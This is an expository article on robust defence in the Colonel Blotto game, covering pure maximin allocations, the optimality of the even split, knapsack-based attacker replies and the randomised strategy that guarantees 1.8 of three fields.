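# Robust defence in the Colonel Blotto game: dividing troops to withstand every possible attack

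## What is the Colonel Blotto game, and what makes a defence robust?

The Colonel Blotto game is a model from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on other people's decisions. Two commanders each divide a fixed number of troops among several battlefields, and the larger force on each field wins it. A one-troop margin is enough to win, so commanders waste any troops beyond that and all troops on the fields they lose.

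The model applies well beyond armies. In *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, Paarporn and Marden (2026) describe a defender who divides computing power and security software among websites, two politicians who divide their rallies and advertising, and two firms that compete for customers region by region. The problem is harder for a defender who must commit first and cannot adjust later, because a split that does well against one attack can fail badly against another. A defence is robust if its worst result across all possible attacks is still acceptable.

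### From Borel's game to attacker and defender

The French mathematician Émile Borel published the game in 1921, several years before John von Neumann's founding work on games of strategy. Perchet, Rigollet and Le Gouic (2022) recount in *An Algorithmic Solution to the Blotto Game using Multi-marginal Couplings* that Borel's paper already contained the idea of choosing a strategy at random. The paper covered both endlessly divisible forces and forces that come in whole units.

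Grometstein and Shoham (1989), in *Colonel Richard's Game*, traced Colonel Blotto to a puzzle in H. Phillips's *The Week-End Problems Book* of 1933. In that puzzle, three enemy units occupy four mountain fortresses in an unknown arrangement, and Blotto has four units to send against them. In 1949, J. W. Tukey wrote about Blotto in the journal *Econometrica* as someone readers should already know.

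Many accounts nevertheless credit the name to Gross and Wagner's *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game* (1950), a June memorandum from RAND, a research organisation then working for the US Air Force. The memorandum did make the name standard. In its version of the game, Blotto and "the enemy" divide their forces, as finely as they like, among hills of different value. Blotto gains a hill's value if his force there is larger, loses that value if the enemy's is larger, and scores nothing on a tie. Gross and Wagner solved the game for two hills with forces of any size, and for some cases with more hills and equal forces. According to Paarporn and Marden, the two-hill solution remained the state of the art for over fifty years, until the economist Brian Roberson solved the game for unequal forces on three or more fields of equal value in 2006.

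Both sides attack in the RAND version. In *Systems Defense Games*, Shubik and Weber (1981) instead had one side protect a set of targets while the other tries to destroy them. They also let the value of a target depend on which others survive. In their example, the defender has three missile sites, and losing any two brings down the whole defensive system. The classic game is the special case in which each target has a separate value and these values are added up. Shubik and Weber asked how large a defence must be to guarantee success, and how well a smaller one can expect to do.

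### Troops, timing and aims

Let D be the number of troops the defender has, A the number the attacker has, and n the number of battlefields. An allocation, or split, lists how many troops a side sends to each field. The defender's allocation is x = (x₁, …, xₙ), which sums to D, and the attacker's is y = (y₁, …, yₙ), which sums to A. Game theorists call an allocation a pure strategy. Neither side gains by holding troops back, since adding troops to a field never turns a win there into a loss.

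Troops may be whole or divisible. Behnezhad, Blum and colleagues (2019) call these the discrete and continuous variants in *Optimal Strategies of Blotto Games*. Divisible troops can represent resources such as money or fuel, and they give each commander infinitely many allocations. Whole troops give finitely many, so a table can list every defence against every attack. For example, six whole troops can be divided among three fields in 28 ways, counting (4,1,1) and (1,4,1) as different.

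Versions of the game also differ in timing. In the classic game, described by Kovenock and Roberson (2010) in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, each player distributes a fixed resource without knowing the other's distribution. Game theorists call such moves simultaneous, even if they are made at different times, because neither side can react to the other. In a sequential game, one side commits and the other responds. Powell (2009) argues in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* that many real allocation problems are sequential: a state guarding against terrorism generally places some or all of its resources before the attacker decides where to strike.

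The literature considers two main aims for a commander. One is to hold as many fields as possible or, where fields differ in worth, as much total value as possible. The other is to win a majority, and the standard example is an American presidential election. Behnezhad and colleagues point out that a candidate wants the best chance of reaching 270 electoral votes, and that a plan that wins more votes on average may be less likely to reach 270.

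The same gap can occur with three fields. Suppose one defence holds all three fields half the time and only one the other half, while a second always holds exactly two. Both hold two fields on average, but the first holds a majority only half the time, while the second always does.

Shubik and Weber remark that with three targets and equal forces the two aims are essentially the same. This holds for finely divisible troops because neither side can have the larger force on all three fields, so unless a field is drawn, one side wins two and the other wins one. When troops come only in whole units, draws are common, and a defender who keeps drawn fields may end up with all three. The two aims can then differ even when the forces are equal.

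### Six troops on three fields

The running example is a small game with three battlefields of equal worth and D = 6, in which troops are sent in whole numbers. The attacker needs more troops than the defender to take a field, so the defender keeps every field where the numbers match, including any field where neither side sends troops. Mott, Grimsman and Paarporn (2026), in *Information Structure of Defection Decisions in a Colonel Blotto Model of Deterrence*, use the same rule in a game with two fields. Other rules for draws exist, and when troops are whole numbers the choice of rule can change the answer. Unless the aim is a majority, a result means the number of fields the defender keeps.

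Suppose the attacker also has 6 troops. The defender spreads its troops evenly, (2,2,2), and the attacker sends (3,3,0). The attacker takes the first two fields, with three troops against two on each, and the defender keeps the third, where it faces nobody. The defender has lost the majority of the fields to an army of the same size.

Against (4,1,1), the same defence loses the first field and keeps the other two. If the attacker plays (2,2,2), every field is a draw and the defender keeps all three. An even split can therefore keep one, two or three fields, depending on how the attacker divides their troops.

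### The guarantee of a defence

A defender who wants one number for each defence can take the worst result. Write H(x, y) for the number of fields that the defender keeps when it plays x and the attacker plays y:

H(x, y) = the number of fields i with xᵢ ≥ yᵢ

The guarantee of an allocation x is then

G(x) = the minimum of H(x, y) over all attacks y

The guarantee is what the defender still holds after the most damaging attack, which game theorists call the attacker's best response. It depends on A, so a defender who does not know A has a further problem. A single attack can prove an upper bound on a guarantee. For example, the attack (3,3,0) proves that the defence (2,2,2) cannot guarantee more than one field against six troops. Proving a lower bound takes more work because the argument must cover every attack.

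The pure maximin allocation is the single allocation with the highest guarantee. It achieves

M = the maximum over x of [the minimum over y of H(x, y)]

The order of the two operations matches the order of play. The defender chooses x first, foreseeing that the attacker will respond with the y that is worst for the defender, so it picks the x that leaves it best off after that response. Several allocations may tie for best.

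A defender can also leave the choice to chance. A mixed strategy p gives each allocation x a probability p(x), and the allocations with a probability above zero form its support. Its guarantee is an average:

G(p) = the minimum over y of Σₓ p(x) H(x, y)

This is the expected number of fields kept against the attack that does the most damage to the whole mixture. In any single play, the defender may have a bad draw and keep fewer. The minimum needs to cover only single attacks, because a randomising attacker does the average damage of the attacks it mixes, which cannot exceed that of the most damaging one. A defender who cares about a majority can use the probability of keeping a majority instead of the expected number. Behnezhad and colleagues define such a guarantee as achieving at least a given result with at least a given probability against every strategy of the opponent.

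Equilibrium brings in the attacker's own choice. Let q be a mixed strategy for the attacker, and let H(p, q) be the expected number of fields kept when both sides randomise independently. A pair of strategies P and Q is an equilibrium if, for every alternative p and q,

H(p, Q) ≤ H(P, Q) ≤ H(P, q)

The left-hand inequality means the defender cannot gain by switching from P while the attacker keeps Q. The right-hand inequality means the attacker cannot lower the result by switching from Q while the defender keeps P.

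Every field that the defender loses goes to the attacker, so the two sides' interests are exactly opposed. For games of this kind von Neumann's minimax theorem ensures that all equilibria give the same expected result, the value of the game:

V = the maximum over p of [the minimum over q of H(p, q)] = the minimum over q of [the maximum over p of H(p, q)]

The value is the highest expected result the defender can guarantee by randomising over allocations. The attacker can also randomise so that the defender expects no more than this. The value is never below M, because a single allocation is a mixed strategy that plays that allocation with probability 1.

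Mott and colleagues give a toy game small enough to check all of this by eye. Each side has two troops, and there are two fields. The table shows how many fields the defender keeps.

| Defence | Attack (2,0) | Attack (1,1) | Attack (0,2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,0) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (0,2) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The lowest number in every row is 1, so each allocation guarantees one field and M = 1. A defender who picks each row with probability 1/3 expects (2 + 1 + 1)/3 = 4/3 fields against every column. If the attacker picks each column with probability 1/3, every row also gives the defender an expected 4/3 fields. Neither side can do better by changing strategy alone, so the pair is an equilibrium and V = 4/3.

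M and V are equal when the table contains a saddle point, an entry that is both the lowest in its row and the highest in its column. As Grometstein and Shoham explain, both sides can then play a single allocation openly, since the opponent gains nothing from knowing it. The toy table has no saddle point.

Other authors use different terms for these ideas. Grometstein and Shoham use "rating" for the guarantee of a mixed strategy, and Paarporn and Marden use "security strategy" for a strategy that secures the value.

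### What the attacker knows

A defender should choose among these guarantees based on what the attacker can learn before moving. The attacker may see the actual allocation, know only the probabilities used to choose it, or know neither, and discussions of Blotto often don't distinguish these cases.

An attacker can often see the defence before striking, because walls, bases and fixed missile batteries are hard to hide. *Defending Critical Infrastructure* assumes this in its models, which have sequential moves and "information transparency", and applies them to the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve and an electricity transmission system. The fitting notion of robustness here is the pure maximin allocation. Randomising does not help the defender, because the attacker waits for the draw and then responds to it. The defender's expected result is an average of what the individual allocations guarantee,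 which cannot exceed the best of those guarantees. The defender may also know far less than the attacker. In *A sequentially variant Blotto game with one-sided and incomplete information*, the attacker observes the defence perfectly, but the defender does not know how much the attacker values each site.

Suppose instead that the attacker has watched a patrol for months and learned how often the guards visit each gate, but does not know where they will be tomorrow. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* describes this as the founding assumption of a family of security models in which the defender commits to a randomised strategy and the attacker studies it before responding. Applications include the ARMOR programme at Los Angeles airport and the IRIS programme of the US Federal Air Marshals. Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott (2025) analyse the same order of play in *Analytical Stackelberg Resource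 Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games*. A robust defender here wants the mixed strategy with the highest G(p). The defender could publish the probabilities without lowering that guarantee, as long as each day's draw stays secret until the attacker has committed.

If the attacker knows neither the allocation nor the probabilities, the game is the classic simultaneous one, and the usual solution is an equilibrium. Because the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, the defender's equilibrium strategy is also a mixed strategy with the highest guarantee, the same V as in the watched patrol, but the reasons for playing it differ. V is the most the defender can count on against an attacker who has studied the probabilities. When the attacker is uninformed, securing V is a precaution, and a defender with good evidence about the attacker's habits might try for more than V and accept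 the risk of getting less.

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* addresses the problem that real defenders may not know how closely an attacker has been watching them. In a zero-sum game, this uncertainty does little harm, because the same mixed strategy secures V whether or not the attacker has learned the probabilities. A leak of the day's actual allocation is more serious, because the defender is then guaranteed only what that allocation secures on its own.

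## Which single allocation holds best when the attacker can see it?

If the attacker can see the defender's troops, the defender needs the pure maximin allocation, which is the fixed allocation that loses least when the attacker exploits it fully. Paarporn and Marden point out that any opponent who can anticipate a fixed allocation can exploit it.

With six troops on each side and three equal fields, a defender who commits first can be sure of only one field. If the attacker had to commit first, the defender could match every attacking force, draw on every field and keep all three. UC Santa Barbara's *Game Theory Lecture #9* contains a proof that, when interests are exactly opposed, a side can never guarantee itself a better result by committing to a single choice first than by seeing the opponent's choice and replying.

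### The attacker's best reply

Suppose first that all fields are worth the same. The defender keeps drawn fields, so an attacker needs xᵢ + 1 troops to take a field that holds xᵢ. Call this number the field's threshold. The thresholds add up to D + n however the defender divides its troops. Sending more troops than the threshold, or too few to reach it, wastes them, so the attacker only has to choose which fields to take.

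Since every field counts the same, the attacker should buy the cheapest field first, then the next cheapest, and stop when the money runs out. No other plan takes more fields, because any k fields cost at least as much as the k cheapest. Let Sₖ be the total number of troops in the k smallest garrisons. The attacker can take k fields exactly when

Sₖ + k ≤ A

The defender's loss is the largest k that satisfies this condition, and its guarantee is n minus that loss.

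Frank and Murota (2018), in *Discrete Decreasing Minimization, Part I*, compare (1,2,6,8) with (4,4,4,5) to show how one list of whole numbers can be more even than another with the same total. If each number is the size of a garrison, the lists are two ways to spread 17 troops over four fields.

| Fields taken | Troops needed against (1,2,6,8) | Troops needed against (4,4,4,5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
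| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 | 15 |
| 4 | 21 | 21 |

An attacker with 12 troops takes three fields from the uneven defence and two from the even one. The strong garrisons of 6 and 8 do little for the uneven defence, since the attacker takes the weak fields first. The last row is the same for both defences because taking all four fields requires 17 + 4 troops in either case.

### Why the even split is best

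The even split is the best allocation for equal fields, whatever the size of the attack. To prove this, let q be the whole part of D/n and r the remainder. The even split sends q + 1 troops to r of the fields and q troops to the other n − r. Its k smallest garrisons add up to

Eₖ = kq, or kq + k − (n − r) if that is larger

Now take any other allocation and look at its k-th smallest garrison. If that garrison has q troops or fewer, then so do all the smaller ones, and the k smallest add up to at most kq. If it has q + 1 or more, then each of the n − k larger garrisons also has at least q + 1. That leaves at most

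D − (n − k)(q + 1) = kq + k − (n − r)

troops for the k smallest. Neither total is greater than Eₖ. The even split therefore makes one field as expensive as possible to take, and also two fields, three fields and so on, all at once.

This proof does not use A, so a defender of equal fields can choose the even split without knowing how many troops the attacker has. No other allocation has this property, apart from the same garrisons in a different order. For some k, the k smallest garrisons in an uneven allocation must total less than Eₖ, because otherwise its sorted garrisons would match those of the even split. An attack just large enough to take those k fields then does more damage to the uneven allocation than to the even split.

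Mathematicians call this comparison majorisation. *Discrete Decreasing Minimization, Part II* (2018) defines one list as majorised by another if the totals are equal and, for every k, its k largest entries add up to no more than the other list's. It follows that its k smallest entries add up to at least as much as the other list's, and the attacker targets the smallest entries first. *Decreasing Minimization on M-convex Sets* (2020) calls a whole-number list "near-uniform" if its largest and smallest entries differ by at most 1, as they do in the even split.

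Frank and Murota extend the result to M-convex sets, a wider class of sets of whole-number lists. The most even list in such a set still has the smallest sum of its k largest entries, for every k. Allocations form an M-convex set when each field has a minimum garrison or a maximum capacity, so a defender with these limits should still choose the most even allocation the limits allow.

When n divides D, every field has the same price, D/n + 1, and the loss is easy to calculate:

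loss = the whole part of A/(D/n + 1), but never more than n

With ten fields and 100 troops on each side, the even split puts ten troops on each field, so the attacker needs 11 to win a field. The attacker can take nine fields with 99 troops, and the one troop left over is too few to take the tenth, so the defender holds only that field.

No other allocation guarantees more than the even split. Taking all ten fields requires 110 troops under any split, more than the attacker has, so every allocation holds at least one field, and the proof shows that none guarantees two. Even putting all 100 troops on one field gives the same guarantee, because the attacker can take the nine empty fields with one troop each but then has too few left to take the tenth. Against a smaller attack, the even split does better than this concentrated defence. An attacker with 50 troops takes four fields from the even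 split and nine from the concentrated defence.

The same thing happens in any game with equal forces once there are enough troops. The attacker can take all but the largest garrison of an even split if D is greater than n(n − 2), which requires at least 4 troops on three fields and 81 on ten. The running example, with six troops on each side, is past that point. All 28 of the defender's allocations guarantee exactly one field, so ranking them requires a finer measure than the worst case.

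If n does not divide D, the attacker needs q + 1 troops to take some fields and q + 2 to take the rest, and takes the weaker fields first. The loss formula can then underestimate the number of fields lost. With seven troops on three fields and A = 6, the attacker needs an average of 10/3 troops per field, and the formula gives a loss of one field. The fields actually require 3, 3 and 4 troops, so the attacker can take two with exactly six.

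### How many troops a certain defence needs

To hold every field, the defender must match the attacker's whole army on each one, because the attacker may send everything to one field. This requires D ≥ nA, for example 18 troops against 6 on three fields, or 1,000 against 100 on ten.

Shubik and Weber note that the game has a solution in single allocations whenever the defender can post a superior force at every target, which they call "correct but trivial". They score a draw as half a target, so the defender needs slightly more than A troops on each. Because they find this result trivial, they argue for a better model in which defence has a cost. They sketch a two-stage game in which each side first pays for a force of its chosen size and then assigns it to targets, and the cost counts against the value of the targets it holds.

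A defender with a limited budget may prefer a certain hold on fewer fields. To be sure of h fields, it must make any t = n − h + 1 fields too expensive to take together. The t smallest garrisons must then add up to at least B = A + 1 − t. The largest of these t garrisons has at least B/t troops, rounded up, and each of the other n − t fields must hold at least as many. When B is positive, the smallest sufficient force is therefore

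D = B + (n − t) × (B/t rounded up)

and an even split of that force is enough. For ten fields and an attacker with 100 troops, this gives the following requirements.

| Fields the defender can be sure of | Troops needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 91 |
| 2 | 103 |
| 3 | 117 |
| 4 | 136 |
| 5 | 159 |
| 6 | 196 |
| 7 | 247 |
| 8 | 329 |
| 9 | 499 |
| 10 | 1,000 |

Holding a majority of the fields, six of ten, takes 196 troops, just under twice the attacker's force. Holding all ten for certain takes ten times the attacker's force, and the last field alone adds 501 troops. A defender that can tolerate some loss can do without most of the troops a perfect defence needs.

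On three fields, a defender with eight troops can be majority-safe against an attacker with six. Against the split (3,3,2), the attacker needs 4, 4 and 3 troops to win the respective fields, so winning any two takes at least seven. This split would protect a system like Shubik and Weber's three missile sites, which fails when it loses any two, provided that the larger force wins each site and the defender keeps draws. The defender's six troops in the running example are majority-safe only against five or fewer.

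### When some fields are worth more

If fields differ in value, with field i worth vᵢ, the field that takes the fewest troops to win is no longer always the right one to take first. The attacker looks for the most valuable set of fields that can be won with at most A troops in total. This is the knapsack problem of packing a bag with the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. *From Battlefields to Elections* (Behnezhad, Blum and colleagues, 2018) used it to describe the attacker's reply. *Adversarial Knapsack for Sequential Competitive Resource Allocation* (Thakoor, Kannan and Prasanna, 2025) extended it to the defender, who sets the weights of the items to minimise the value of the best bag.

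An attacker who ranks fields by value per troop can choose badly. Suppose the fields are worth 3, 2 and 1 points, and the attacker has four troops. Against the defence (3,4,0), winning them takes 4, 5 and 1 troops respectively. The third field offers the most points per troop, but an attacker who takes it first has only three troops left, too few to win either of the others. Sending all four troops to the first field wins 3 points instead of 1.

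An exact method builds up the answer field by field. Let F(i, b) be the most value that the attacker can take from the first i fields with b troops. The attacker either leaves field i alone or pays for it, so

F(i, b) = the larger of F(i − 1, b) and vᵢ + F(i − 1, b − xᵢ − 1)

where the second option exists only if b is at least xᵢ + 1. Filling in a table of these numbers takes about n × A steps, and the last entry is the defender's loss.

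The defender now has seven troops on the same three fields, and the attacker still has four. The near-even split (3,2,2) is the best allocation when the fields are equal. The table compares it with (4,2,1) and shows in bold the sets of fields that four troops can win.

| Set of fields, by value | Total value | Price under (3,2,2) | Price under (4,2,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | **4** | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | **3** | **3** |
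| 1 | 1 | **3** | **2** |
| 2 and 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 and 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| all three | 6 | 10 | 10 |

The near-even split loses the most valuable field. If the defender moves one troop there from the least valuable field, the attacker needs 5 troops to take it, one more than it has. Taking both of the other fields would also require 5 troops, so the attacker can take only one of them, and the defender keeps at least 4 of the 6 points.

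It is possible to find every allocation that does this well. To lose no more than 2, the defender must make two things unaffordable: the field worth 3, and the pair worth 2 and 1. Every other set worth 3 or more contains one of these. The conditions are

x₁ + 1 ≥ 5, so x₁ ≥ 4

x₂ + x₃ + 2 ≥ 5, so x₂ + x₃ ≥ 3

The two requirements together use all seven troops, so both must hold exactly. The solutions are (4,0,3), (4,1,2), (4,2,1) and (4,3,0). The other 32 possible allocations lose at least 3. No allocation can limit the loss to 1, because that would need four troops on each of the two most valuable fields, or eight in all.

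One of the four, (4,0,3), leaves the field worth 2 empty. The attacker takes it with one troop and has three left, but needs four to take the last field, so (4,0,3) has the same guarantee as (4,2,1). Against a single attacking troop, (4,2,1) is better because it loses nothing, while (4,0,3) loses 2.

### Dividing troops in proportion to value

Dividing the troops among the fields in proportion to their values is a natural but unreliable rule. In the example, it gives 3.5, 2.33 and 1.17 troops, which round to (4,2,1), one of the best allocations.

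Thakoor and colleagues prove that dividing troops in proportion to the fields' values is the best defence in a different game, where troops are divisible and an attacker who sends half the troops needed to take a field gets half its value. The attacker starts with the field that offers the most value per troop, so the average return per troop is at least the total value of the fields divided by the number of troops needed to take them all. Under a proportional division, every field offers exactly that return, so the attacker can do no better.

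In Blotto the attacker gets all of a field or none of it, so defending fields in proportion to their value can waste troops. Thakoor and colleagues give an example with two fields, worth 50 and 100, and an attacker who has 12 troops but would need 15 to take both. If the defender places 4 troops on the smaller field and 9 on the larger, the attacker needs 5 and 10 to take them, in proportion to their value, and can take the field worth 100. If the defender instead places 1 and 12, the attacker would need 13 troops to take the larger field, so the defender loses only the field worth 50. The three troops moved were not protecting the smaller field, because the attacker had enough troops to take it in either case.

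Putting the top fields entirely out of reach isn't always best, as another of their examples shows. Three fields are worth 10 each and three are worth 3 each. The attacker has 235 troops and would need 390 to take all six. If the defence is roughly proportional to value, with each large field requiring 100 troops and each small one 30, the attacker can take two large fields and one small one, worth 23 in total. If large fields instead require 120 troops and small ones 10, the attacker can still take any one large field, but two would require 240. The best the attacker can do is one large field and all three small ones, worth 19.

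Thakoor and colleagues also give limits on what any allocation can achieve. Let k be nA/(D + n) rounded down. The attacker needs an average of (D + n)/n troops to take a field, so A troops are always enough to take the k fields that need the fewest, and the defender must lose at least the combined value of the k least valuable fields. If every field needs the same number of troops, the attacker can take no more than k fields, so the loss is at most the combined value of the k most valuable. When all fields have the same value, these two limits are equal and give the earlier loss formula. In the 3-2-1 example, k is 1, the limits are 1 and 3, and the best result is a loss of 2.

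When fields have equal value, the even split is best against every attack size, but with unequal values the best allocation can depend on the size of the attack. In one example from Thakoor and colleagues' partial-gains game with whole-number prices, two fields are worth 14 and 26 and the prices total 4. The best prices are (1,3) against two attacking troops but (2,2) against one.

### Averaging two good allocations

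If troops are divisible, the attacker can take a field with any margin over its garrison, however small, rather than a whole extra troop. The attacker can therefore take a set of fields whenever the defender has fewer than A troops on them in total.

Suppose the defender wants to hold a value of at least u. Behnezhad and colleagues (2018) call a set of fields critical if losing it would leave the defender with less than u. They award draws to the opponent, so their defender needs more than A troops on every critical set. If the defender keeps draws, exactly A is enough, and an allocation x guarantees u precisely when

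the sum of xᵢ over S is at least A, for every critical set S

If two allocations x and x′ both satisfy these conditions, so does their field-by-field average, with weight λ on x and 1 − λ on x′, for any λ between 0 and 1. On any critical set, x and x′ each total at least A, so their average does too. The average also uses D troops and has no negative garrisons, so it guarantees u as well. If u is the highest guarantee available, then x, x′ and all their averages are pure maximin allocations. Behnezhad and colleagues (2019) call the set of solutions convex because it has this property.

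The average of x and x′ is one fixed allocation, so playing it differs from tossing a coin between them. For example, the average of (2,0) and (0,2) is (1,1), which a coin toss would never produce.

Averaging gives a second proof that the even split is best for equal fields, at least when troops are divisible. Every rearrangement of a pure maximin allocation's garrisons is equally good, so the average of all the rearrangements is too, and that average puts the same number of troops on every field. The same argument shows that when only some fields are equal in value, there is a best allocation that gives those fields equal garrisons.

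Troops must be whole, but the average of two allocations may contain fractions. For example, the average of (4,0,3) and (4,3,0) is (4,1.5,1.5), which is not a legal move. Averages with only whole numbers can be used, such as (4,2,1), the average of (4,1,2) and (4,3,0).

Divisible troops also change the result of the 3-2-1 example. The attacker no longer needs a whole extra troop to win each field, so (4,2,1) now loses the two smaller fields to an attack of just over 2 and just over 1. To keep the loss below 3, the defender would need four troops on the top field and four more split between the other two, but it has only seven. Thakoor and colleagues work out the least possible loss for three fields worth v₁ ≤ v₂ ≤ v₃, with draws going to the defender, as follows.

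| Size of attack | Least possible loss | One way to achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to D/3 | nothing | A troops on every field |
| Above D/3, up to D/2 | v₁ | A troops on each of the two most valuable fields |
| Above D/2, up to 2D/3 | the smaller of v₃ and v₁ + v₂ | A/2 troops on every field, or A on the most valuable |
| Above 2D/3, up to D | v₁ + v₂ | A troops on the most valuable field |

Four attackers against seven defenders fall in the third row, where both options lose 3, so the near-even split (3,2,2) and (4,2,1) are equally good. In the original example, (4,2,1) did better only because troops had to move in whole units.

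### Finding the best allocation in larger games

A game with three fields can be solved by hand, but the number of critical sets can double with each added field. For divisible troops, Behnezhad and colleagues (2018) avoid listing every set by treating the conditions as a linear program, a problem whose constraints all limit sums of the unknowns. They solve it with the ellipsoid method, which tests one allocation at a time and uses a single violated condition, if there is one, to improve the next. They find that condition by solving the attacker's knapsack problem. If the best attack on the allocation takes too much, the fields it takes are a critical set with too few troops.

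Thakoor and colleagues prove that the defender's problem is nevertheless NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also solve a large class of problems for which no fast general method is known. Their proof starts from the task of dividing a list of numbers into two groups with totals as close as possible. Each number becomes the value of a field, the troops needed to take all the fields add up to the total value, and the attacker has half that many troops. However the defender divides its troops, the attacker can take at least one of the two groups in the closest division, because they cannot both require more than half the total. If the number of troops needed to take each field equals the field's value, the attacker can gain no more than the value of the less valuable group. The defender's smallest possible loss is therefore the smaller total in the closest division, so computing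 it also solves the division problem.

The two results are compatible. Dividing a list of numbers is hard only when the numbers are extremely large, and the knapsack step in the ellipsoid method is fast when field values are whole numbers of moderate size. The computation is therefore fast for a defender who grades its sites from 1 to 10.

When troops can't be split, a linear program may return fractions of a troop, so researchers have looked for allocations that are provably close to the best. Behnezhad and colleagues first replaced the attacker with a weaker one who takes fields in order of value per troop. This attacker wins at most w less than the best attack would, where w is the value of the most valuable field. If u is the best possible guarantee, the allocation that does best against the weaker attacker therefore holds at least u − w against the real one. A defender with more troops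 than the attacker can also guarantee w by putting every troop on the most valuable field, so the better of the two allocations guarantees at least u/2.

Behnezhad and colleagues (2019) improved on this with a method that can get as close to the best guarantee as the user likes, though getting closer takes more computing time. It treats the few most valuable fields exactly and uses the weaker attacker for the rest. The two groups cannot be solved one after the other, as their example shows. Four fields are worth 10, 8, 7 and 5, the defender has five troops, the attacker has two, and draws go to the attacker. The best single allocations, such as (2,2,1,0), guarantee the defender 15.

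Suppose instead that the defender puts two troops on the first field and one on the second, and then plans the last two fields separately for each possible attack on the first two. If the attacker sends both troops to the first field, the defender can hold both of the last two fields with one troop on each, for a total of 20. If the attacker sends one troop to the second field, the defender can hold the third field with two troops, for a total of 17. If the attacker ignores the first two fields, the defender gets 18 from those alone. The lowest total is 17, but the defender cannot guarantee it, because the placement of its last two troops would depend on an attack that has not happened yet. The 2019 method avoids this error by checking one fixed allocation against all the attacker's replies at the same time.

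## What does a defender gain by randomising in secret?

A defender who reveals how it has divided six troops across three fields can be sure of only one field against an attacker who also has six troops. If it instead picks the allocation at random and keeps it secret, it is guaranteed an average of 1.8 fields. This holds even if the attacker knows every probability the defender uses, as long as it does not know which allocation was picked.

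### The minimax theorem

Without randomisation, the side that commits first can be at a disadvantage. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that randomising removes this disadvantage in any finite table where one side's gain is the other's loss. The highest guarantee the defender can get from a mixed strategy p and the lowest cap the attacker can impose with a mixed strategy q both equal V.

It is easy to see that no guarantee can exceed a cap, since both hold when p meets q. The harder part is that the best guarantee and the best cap actually meet. One proof uses linear programming. Lee (2004), in *New Fictitious Play Procedure for Solving Blotto Games*, writes out the two problems. In the notation used here, the defender chooses probabilities p(x) and a number v, and makes v as large as possible subject to

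Σₓ p(x) H(x, y) ≥ v for every attack y

The attacker chooses probabilities q(y) and a number w, and makes w as small as possible subject to

Σᵧ q(y) H(x, y) ≤ w for every defence x

These two programs are duals, meaning each is the other with the roles of rows and columns exchanged. They have the same optimum by the duality theorem of linear programming.

This is why the defender's strategies with the best guarantee are also the equilibrium strategies. Suppose the defender's strategy P has the highest guarantee and the attacker's strategy Q has the lowest cap. If P is played against Q, the result is at least V and at most V, so it is V, and neither side can improve on it alone. Conversely, in any equilibrium the attacker cannot lower the result, so the defender's strategy guarantees it. The defender cannot raise it either, so the attacker's strategy caps it. Because no guarantee exceeds V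 and no cap is below it, this result must be V.

There may be several equilibria, but the defender does not have to guess which one the attacker has in mind. Dziubiński (2025) points out in *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* that the strategies are interchangeable, meaning that any optimal defence forms an equilibrium with any optimal attack.

### How six troops guarantee 1.8 fields

In the running example the defender can draw its garrisons from this table.

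| Garrisons | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0, 2 and 4 | 2/5 |
| 0, 3 and 3 | 1/5 |
| 1, 1 and 4 | 1/5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1/5 |

It then assigns the three numbers to the three fields in random order. Counting the first row twice gives five equally likely rows with fifteen numbers, and each of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 appears three times. Every field therefore has a garrison of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, each with probability 1/5.

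An attacker who sends s troops takes a field if the garrison is s − 1 or smaller. The probability of that is s/5 when s is at most 5. A sixth troop on the same field adds nothing, so the probability is never more than s/5. The expected number of fields lost is the sum of the three probabilities:

s₁/5 + s₂/5 + s₃/5 = 6/5

The garrisons on different fields depend on each other because they must add up to six, but the expected number of fields lost is still the sum of the expectations for each field. The defender therefore expects to keep at least 3 − 6/5 = 9/5 fields.

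Every attack that uses all six troops and sends no more than five to one field takes exactly 1.2 fields on average. For example, (2,2,2) takes two fields against the garrisons 1, 1 and 4, which occur with probability 1/5, and one field against any of the other three rows, which together have probability 4/5. The attack (6,0,0) does slightly worse because it always takes one field.

The attacker can use the same mixture to prove that the defender can expect no more. Each field then faces 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 attackers with equal chance. A garrison of t keeps its field if the attack there is t or smaller, which has a probability of at most (t + 1)/5. Whatever the defender does, the expected number of fields it keeps is at most

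(t₁ + 1)/5 + (t₂ + 1)/5 + (t₃ + 1)/5 = (6 + 3)/5 = 9/5

The guarantee and the cap agree, so V = 1.8, and the mixture is an equilibrium when both sides play it.

Randomising in secret raises the number of fields the defender keeps from a guaranteed 1 to an average of 1.8, with the same number of troops. A defender who cannot hide its troops needs eight of them to be sure of two fields. The hidden defence will sometimes keep only one field, but never fewer, because every allocation it might draw guarantees at least one.

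### Finding the spread for one field

The mixture in the table comes from a general method. *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto games* (Hart, 2008) uses two simpler games to find optimal strategies for all whole-number Blotto games in which the two sides are equal and the fields are equal.

In the Colonel Lotto game, each side chooses the sizes of its garrisons but not their fields, and the two sides' garrisons are matched at random. A Blotto player can produce the same random matching alone by shuffling its garrisons across the fields. When the fields are equal, the two games have the same value, and an optimal Colonel Lotto strategy shuffled this way is optimal in Blotto. In the running example, this reduces the defender's 28 allocations to seven unordered lists.

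The General Lotto game drops the troop limit for individual draws. Each side chooses a probability for each number of troops on a single field, and only the average number is fixed. In the running example it is 6/3 = 2.

By randomising in secret, the defender can prevent any particular number of attacking troops on a field from being especially effective. If every garrison were certain to be 2, the attacker would send three troops to as many fields as possible, because one or two would achieve nothing and a third would take the field. If garrisons are equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, each of the first five attacking troops on a field adds 1/5 to the chance of taking it, so the attacker gains nothing by concentrating troops or spreading them out.

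For equal forces of D troops on n equal fields, the even spread runs from 0 to M = 2D/n, provided that this is a whole number. An attack takes at most D/(M + 1) fields on average, and the attacker can use the same spread to impose a matching cap. The value is then

V = n(D + n)/(2D + n)

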